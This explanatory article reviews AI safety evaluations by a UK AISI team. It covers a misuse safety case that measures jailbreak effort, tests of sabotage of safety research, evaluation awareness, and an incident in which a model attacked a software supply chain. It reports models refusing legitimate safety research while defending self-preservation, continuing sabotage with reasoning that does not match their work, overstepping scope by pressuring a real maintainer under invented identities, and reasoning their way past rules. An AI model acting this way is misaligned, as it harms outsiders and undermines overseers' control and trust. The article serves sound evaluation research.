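They also read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025. Reports for six of the families mentioned curating data for safety, and only the gpt-oss documents reported tests with adversarial fine-tuning. None mentioned tamper-resistant training, staged release or tracing, though developers may take measures they don't report. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to release a model's weights.

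### A safety case for closed models

Closed models allow more safeguards, but these fail too. Kirk has co-written papers, some with the research organisation FAR.AI (according to its page *Robert Kirk*), showing that attackers can get past layered filters and defences on fine-tuning services. Developers therefore need to know how much effort an attack takes and whether that is enough to deter people.

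Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, worked through this for an imaginary company. Kirk was one of three equal first authors. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a given setting. Here the main claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, does not raise the expected harm above a set threshold. Three claims support it:

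- The model could add that much risk only by helping novices along one particular route to harm. The evidence is expert judgement of tests of the model's dangerous abilities.
- Along that route, the safeguards and the company's policies keep risk below the threshold. The evidence comes from a red team, a risk model and a commitment to fix problems within a month.
- The safeguards will stay in place. This depends on the company's commitments and on outsiders being unable to remove them, which is exactly what fails for open weights.

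For the second claim, experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and paid red-teamers try to get the model to fulfil them. The company records how long each person takes. It doesn't ban red-teamers who get caught, but adds the time a real user would need to obtain a new account. The resulting curve, E(r), is the time needed to get r requests past the safeguards. The risk model then delays the novice's progress by that amount:

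p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here Q is the number of requests a novice makes per day, and p_pre(t) and p_post(t) are the chances of success after t days without and with safeguards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a novice making ten requests a day has a 20% chance of success after 300 requests, or 30 days. If evading the safeguards takes another 60 days, the same chance comes only on day 90, and many people will have given up by then. The annual risk is

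R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the expected number of attempts a year, D is the average damage from a successful one, and f(t) describes how long people are willing to keep trying. The company calculates R with the safeguarded assistant, subtracts R for a world without the assistant, and compares the difference with its threshold.

Testing continues after release because someone may find a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards on any request. In a simulation with example settings, risk crossed the threshold three months after such a jailbreak appeared, so a one-month deadline for fixing it was short enough.

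Clymer and colleagues called this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It fits slow projects that need many requests but works badly for harm that takes a few requests or a few days. The measurement of effort is probably the most useful part because it comes from an experiment, while a, D and f(t) come from expert opinion about rare events.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticised AI safety cases in general from the viewpoint of safety engineering, and included this one among their examples. They argued that an aircraft is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and that test flights are only part of the evidence. People writing AI safety cases mostly start with a finished model and argue that it is safe to release. Feakins and colleagues recommended first trying to eliminate a hazard, for example by changing the pretraining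 data, and then reducing and documenting whatever risk remains.

The criticism is right about the starting point, because the misuse case assumes a model with dangerous abilities and does not address whether the developer could have left them out, as *Deep Ignorance* tried to do. It is less fair about what happens after release, since the case requires continuous testing and a deadline for repairs. Feakins and colleagues also observed that most AI safety cases are purely qualitative, but this one includes an attempt at numerical estimates.

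The misuse case also assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. In 2025, Kirk and his co-authors judged that language models could not fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. Kirk then moved to the alignment red team, where he tests models' behaviour directly.

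## Testing model alignment at the institute

Kirk's team studies propensities, or what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. According to MATS, the team focuses on propensities that could lead to a loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Kirk also mentors researchers through MATS, in a stream run by the institute's red team.

Alexandra Souly, Abby D'Cruz and Xander Davies co-authored all four studies described below. All four use Petri, an open-source testing tool from the AI company Anthropic. Kai Fronsdal, a research affiliate of the institute, worked on two of the studies and was first author of the paper introducing Petri.

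### A simulated AI company

AI companies increasingly use their own models for safety research. A model with the wrong goals could quietly sabotage work meant to catch or correct it. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* by having models act as research assistants at a fictional AI company. The institute published early results on three of Anthropic's Claude models in November 2025, in *Investigating models for misalignment*, and the April 2026 paper added OpenAI's GPT-5.

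In Petri, one language model, the evaluator, tests another by writing the user's messages and making up the result of every tool call. When the tested model opens a file, for example, the evaluator invents the contents. If the tested model refuses or remarks that this looks like a test, the evaluator can rewind the conversation and try something else. The standard version often made it obvious that the situation was a test, through suspiciously convenient tools or clearly fake results. The team made it more realistic by inspecting the requests that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sends to the company's servers, and copying Claude Code's tools and behavior.

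Each scenario combined four factors:

- The purpose of the research, such as making a model less inclined to preserve itself, or just better at mathematics.
- The activity, such as writing training data, summarising experiments or choosing a monitor.
- Whether the model being changed was the tested model itself, which the team called a replacement threat.
- Whether the tested model worked alone or with a user.

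The team found no confirmed sabotage. An automatic grader flagged a few runs, but people reviewed a sample of them and found only false alarms.

However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research, sometimes arguing that a model's self-preservation could be valid, or that a model should not help train itself without human oversight. The purpose of the research affected refusals most, and the threat of replacement made no overall difference. Refusing openly is much better than sabotage, but it is still a problem for a company that wants help making its models easier to control. The team had this problem when Sonnet 4.5 refused to help format the paper's scenario descriptions.

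Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, may make the model behave better than it otherwise would. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.5% of cases without written reasoning and 36.3% with it, compared with 12.7% and 17.1% for the early version of Opus 4.5. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but the team could not read GPT-5's reasoning, so this is only weak evidence that it did not recognise the tests.

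To check the simulator's realism separately from that of the tasks, the team used it to rerun real jobs that institute staff had given Claude Code. They then showed models a real transcript and a simulated one and asked which was the test. The best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Models still easily recognised the sabotage scenarios as tests, mostly because the tasks were unusually sensitive. Souly and Kirk's team argued that this suspicion may be unavoidable, and that it undermines the results less if the same tasks would also make models suspicious in real use.

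### Continuing sabotage already begun

Kirk was first author of the next study, *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, also from April 2026. Kirk, Souly and colleagues tested four newer Claude models inside the actual Claude Code software. UK AISI's post of the same title reports 297 scenarios, while *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a monthly review of papers, reports 270.

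Again no model sabotaged the research unprompted. Refusals had almost disappeared in the two newest models, Mythos Preview and a pre-release Opus 4.7. Mythos Preview left a third of its tasks partly done, but according to the review it did so openly, leaving hard-to-reverse steps to a person. The finding of no sabotage applies only to these scenarios. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), which Kirk co-authored, described leading models sabotaging code and assisting fraud in other experiments.

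Every model scored zero on the first test, so the team added a second to distinguish between them. They used another model to generate transcripts of an agent starting to sabotage a project, then cut the transcripts off at various points and presented them to the tested model as its own history. The tested model could correct the damage, ignore it or continue the sabotage. Mythos Preview actively continued it in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none.

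Mythos Preview was also more deceptive than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. When it carried on and the earlier history included reasoning about sabotage, its reasoning did not match the work it presented to the user 65% of the time, compared with 5–8% for the other two models. The team did not know what caused the difference.

A model will rarely inherit a half-finished plot in ordinary work, although it could happen where several models share a project. The institute therefore treated this test as less direct evidence than the first. When the team asked afterwards, every model identified all of these transcripts as evaluations. Opus 4.7, which had the best record, spontaneously mentioned being tested in 21.7% of the unprompted runs, the highest rate the institute had recorded. Its good record may partly reflect that suspicion.

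One complication in the second test is that a model may recognize that it did not write the history, and may then have no tendency to continue. Kirk and his colleagues call this recognition prefill awareness, and they found little of it in these four models. In separate work, *Prefill awareness*, Africa, Souly and colleagues, including Kirk, found that the ability was shallow and varied between models and datasets. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), again including Kirk, built a benchmark to measure it.

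### The July 2026 incident

On 28 July 2026 the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving a research system. Other staff had been testing how well models could break into simulated computer networks. They had switched off the developers' filters against hacking and allowed the models internet access, partly to let them download tools. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, a model had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs.

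The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs were involved. In the worst case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, trying to plant malicious code in software that other people use. It invented identities to press the software's maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

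Flaws in the test partly explain the behaviour. The institute had not told the models to leave outsiders alone, and an error in some of the prompts made the task look impossible by legitimate means. But the behaviour also appeared in some runs with correct instructions.

### Testing GPT-6 Astra

*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, September 2026), with Kirk as last author, tested whether a newer OpenAI model would do the same. This time everything was simulated and nothing could reach the internet. The team wrote 100 scenarios and ran each five times, again with the developer's filters off. Most scenarios began with a compaction message, the summary an agent keeps of its earlier work when the full record grows too long. The message described many failed attempts at the task but did not suggest attacking outsiders.

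GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project in 29% of samples. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6%, and GPT-5.5, tested on fewer scenarios, in none. The team had singled out ten of the scenarios because GPT-6 Astra misbehaved most in them during early tests. Those ten account for 26 attacks in 50 runs, but they raise its overall figure only slightly. If the 29% covers all 500 runs, the rate in the other 90 scenarios was about 26%.

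Clearer instructions reduced attacks much more. The original prompt listed the networks the model was allowed to attack, and the public internet was not among them. When the team added that anything not listed was out of scope, attacks in the ten scenarios fell from 26 in 50 runs to 4 in 49. Much of the problem was therefore that the model exploited a gap in its instructions, but the remaining attacks broke an explicit rule.

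In the same ten scenarios, GPT-6 Astra asked for permission to do something specific in 82% of runs. It always received an automatic reply telling it to proceed using its best judgement. The model treated this as permission in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting in its reasoning that the message was probably automatic. The two older models never asked.

### What Mythos 5 said and what it did

The institute then returned to the July incident. In the original run, Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the model had made an honest mistake. The institute released the findings in October, and the paper followed in November, with Kirk again as last author.

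The team took the model's summary of its work from just before a key step in the attack and replaced wording that described real people as simulated. They added up to 16 clarifications, for instance that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise and that an attack would affect real people. From each version, they let the model resume the task with simulated tools, and separately asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

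With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope, but its behaviour did not change. With all 16 clarifications, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs, counting those in which it only prepared the next step. The team then added a section to the summary headed with an instruction not to attack, and the model continued in 3 of 25 runs. A real operator would normally put such an instruction in the prompt, where it might have more effect.

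Five other models also often continued after answering that the attack would harm real people, but Opus 5.5 did not. The result depends somewhat on the wording of the question. When the team asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5) showed a clear gap between their answers and actions.

The paper suggests that the alignment training may have generalised less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, a kind of failure Kirk had studied in his doctorate. The team could not test this explanation without knowing how Anthropic had trained the model.

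Järviniemi and colleagues also concluded that Mythos 5 probably engaged in "motivated reasoning", reaching whatever conclusion allowed it to carry on. They listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave for believing the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file in the project meant for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. In 12%, it treated dates in 2026 as a sign of a fake environment, although the year was 2026.

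Mythos 5 gave more of these arguments than less capable Claude models, so lack of ability does not explain them. All of them also supported the same conclusion, but this evidence is a little weaker because the researchers knew the maintainer was real and may have judged arguments for the true conclusion more leniently. Another result avoids this problem. As the attack went on, Mythos 5 stated increasingly often that the maintainer was simulated, although in 18 of 25 runs a separate model judged that the new evidence supported the opposite conclusion.

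The authors suspect that training that rewards finishing tasks may favour this sort of reasoning, but their evidence is indirect. Anthropic had reported "biased reasoning" in its own separate incidents in September. Its monitor would probably have missed the problem in one of them because the model's reasoning made the actions look acceptable. In December, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening.

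### The eight-model comparison

The investigation also ran the September scenarios on eight models. The table gives the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason stated in its reasoning when it did not.

| Model | Tried to deliver | Runs | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | 500 | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 300 | Out of scope or harmful |
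| Opus 4.8 | 8% | 200 | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 500 | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | 500 | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 300 | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | 300 | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 500 | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it expected the attack to be too difficult, so it might go further where attacking was easier. Opus 4.8's figure may be too low because it ran out of working memory in 153 of its 200 runs.

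Neither paper explains why GPT-6 Astra's rate was 29% in September and 32% here. The later figure comes from three runs per scenario instead of five, and with samples of this size a three-point difference could easily be due to chance. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate also rose, from 6% to 7%, with five runs per scenario both times.

### Whether the models noticed

The main objection to all this work is that models may notice the test. In the supply-chain studies, this could distort the results in either direction. Evaluation awareness may make the attack rates too low. But models may also think their surroundings are simulated, which researchers call simulation awareness, and attack because they believe nobody can get hurt.

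Mythos 5 rarely considered that it might be in an alignment test. Anthropic's later models considered the possibility much more often, which makes their improvement hard to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether these models were better aligned or better at spotting tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about which explains the improvement.

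Simulation awareness is mainly a problem for GPT-6 Astra. In 89% of its runs, the output included a statement that the tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for the other models. The team therefore left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the July incident.

In September, Souly and colleagues had replied that GPT-6 Astra's behaviour was worrying anyway. It often attacked while unsure whether its targets were real, and sometimes after describing them as probably real. Some of the flaws it claimed to find in the simulation did not exist. For example, it dismissed a 64-character code as fake because it had counted only 63 characters. Attacking a target outside the permitted scope also breaks the instructions, even in a simulation.

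The later paper added that models also make this mistake outside simulations. In July, Mythos 5 had called real people simulated, and OpenAI had found that in 0.76% of internal traffic its models reasoned that they were in a simulation. The authors therefore recommended treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model states that nothing is real.

That reply is strong for Mythos 5, which had already attacked a real person, but weaker for GPT-6 Astra, which was right that its tool results were fabricated. Astra's behaviour shows that it will break instructions, but 32% may be a poor estimate of how often it would attack real targets.

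One possible remedy is to tell the model that its actions will have consequences. Kirk was doubtful about a version of this in a LessWrong comment. He wrote that a model told that people will review its work may not believe it, or may take the statement as a sign that someone is testing its alignment. He cited an experiment in which a version of OpenAI's o3 kept cheating after such a warning and often reasoned that the threat was a bluff. He thought reading a model's reasoning would help somewhat, but not enough to be sure that a change in behaviour came from a change in belief.

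He has also written about measuring prefill awareness, which he compared with evaluation awareness. He said it was unclear whether any of the available methods gave an upper or a lower bound. He favoured "throwing all reasonable measures at this", trying to reduce measured awareness on all of them when designing a test, and then considering what any remaining awareness might mean for the results. Two measures can differ widely. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test unprompted in 2% of runs, but identified one 45% of the time when the team asked it afterwards what the exercise was for.
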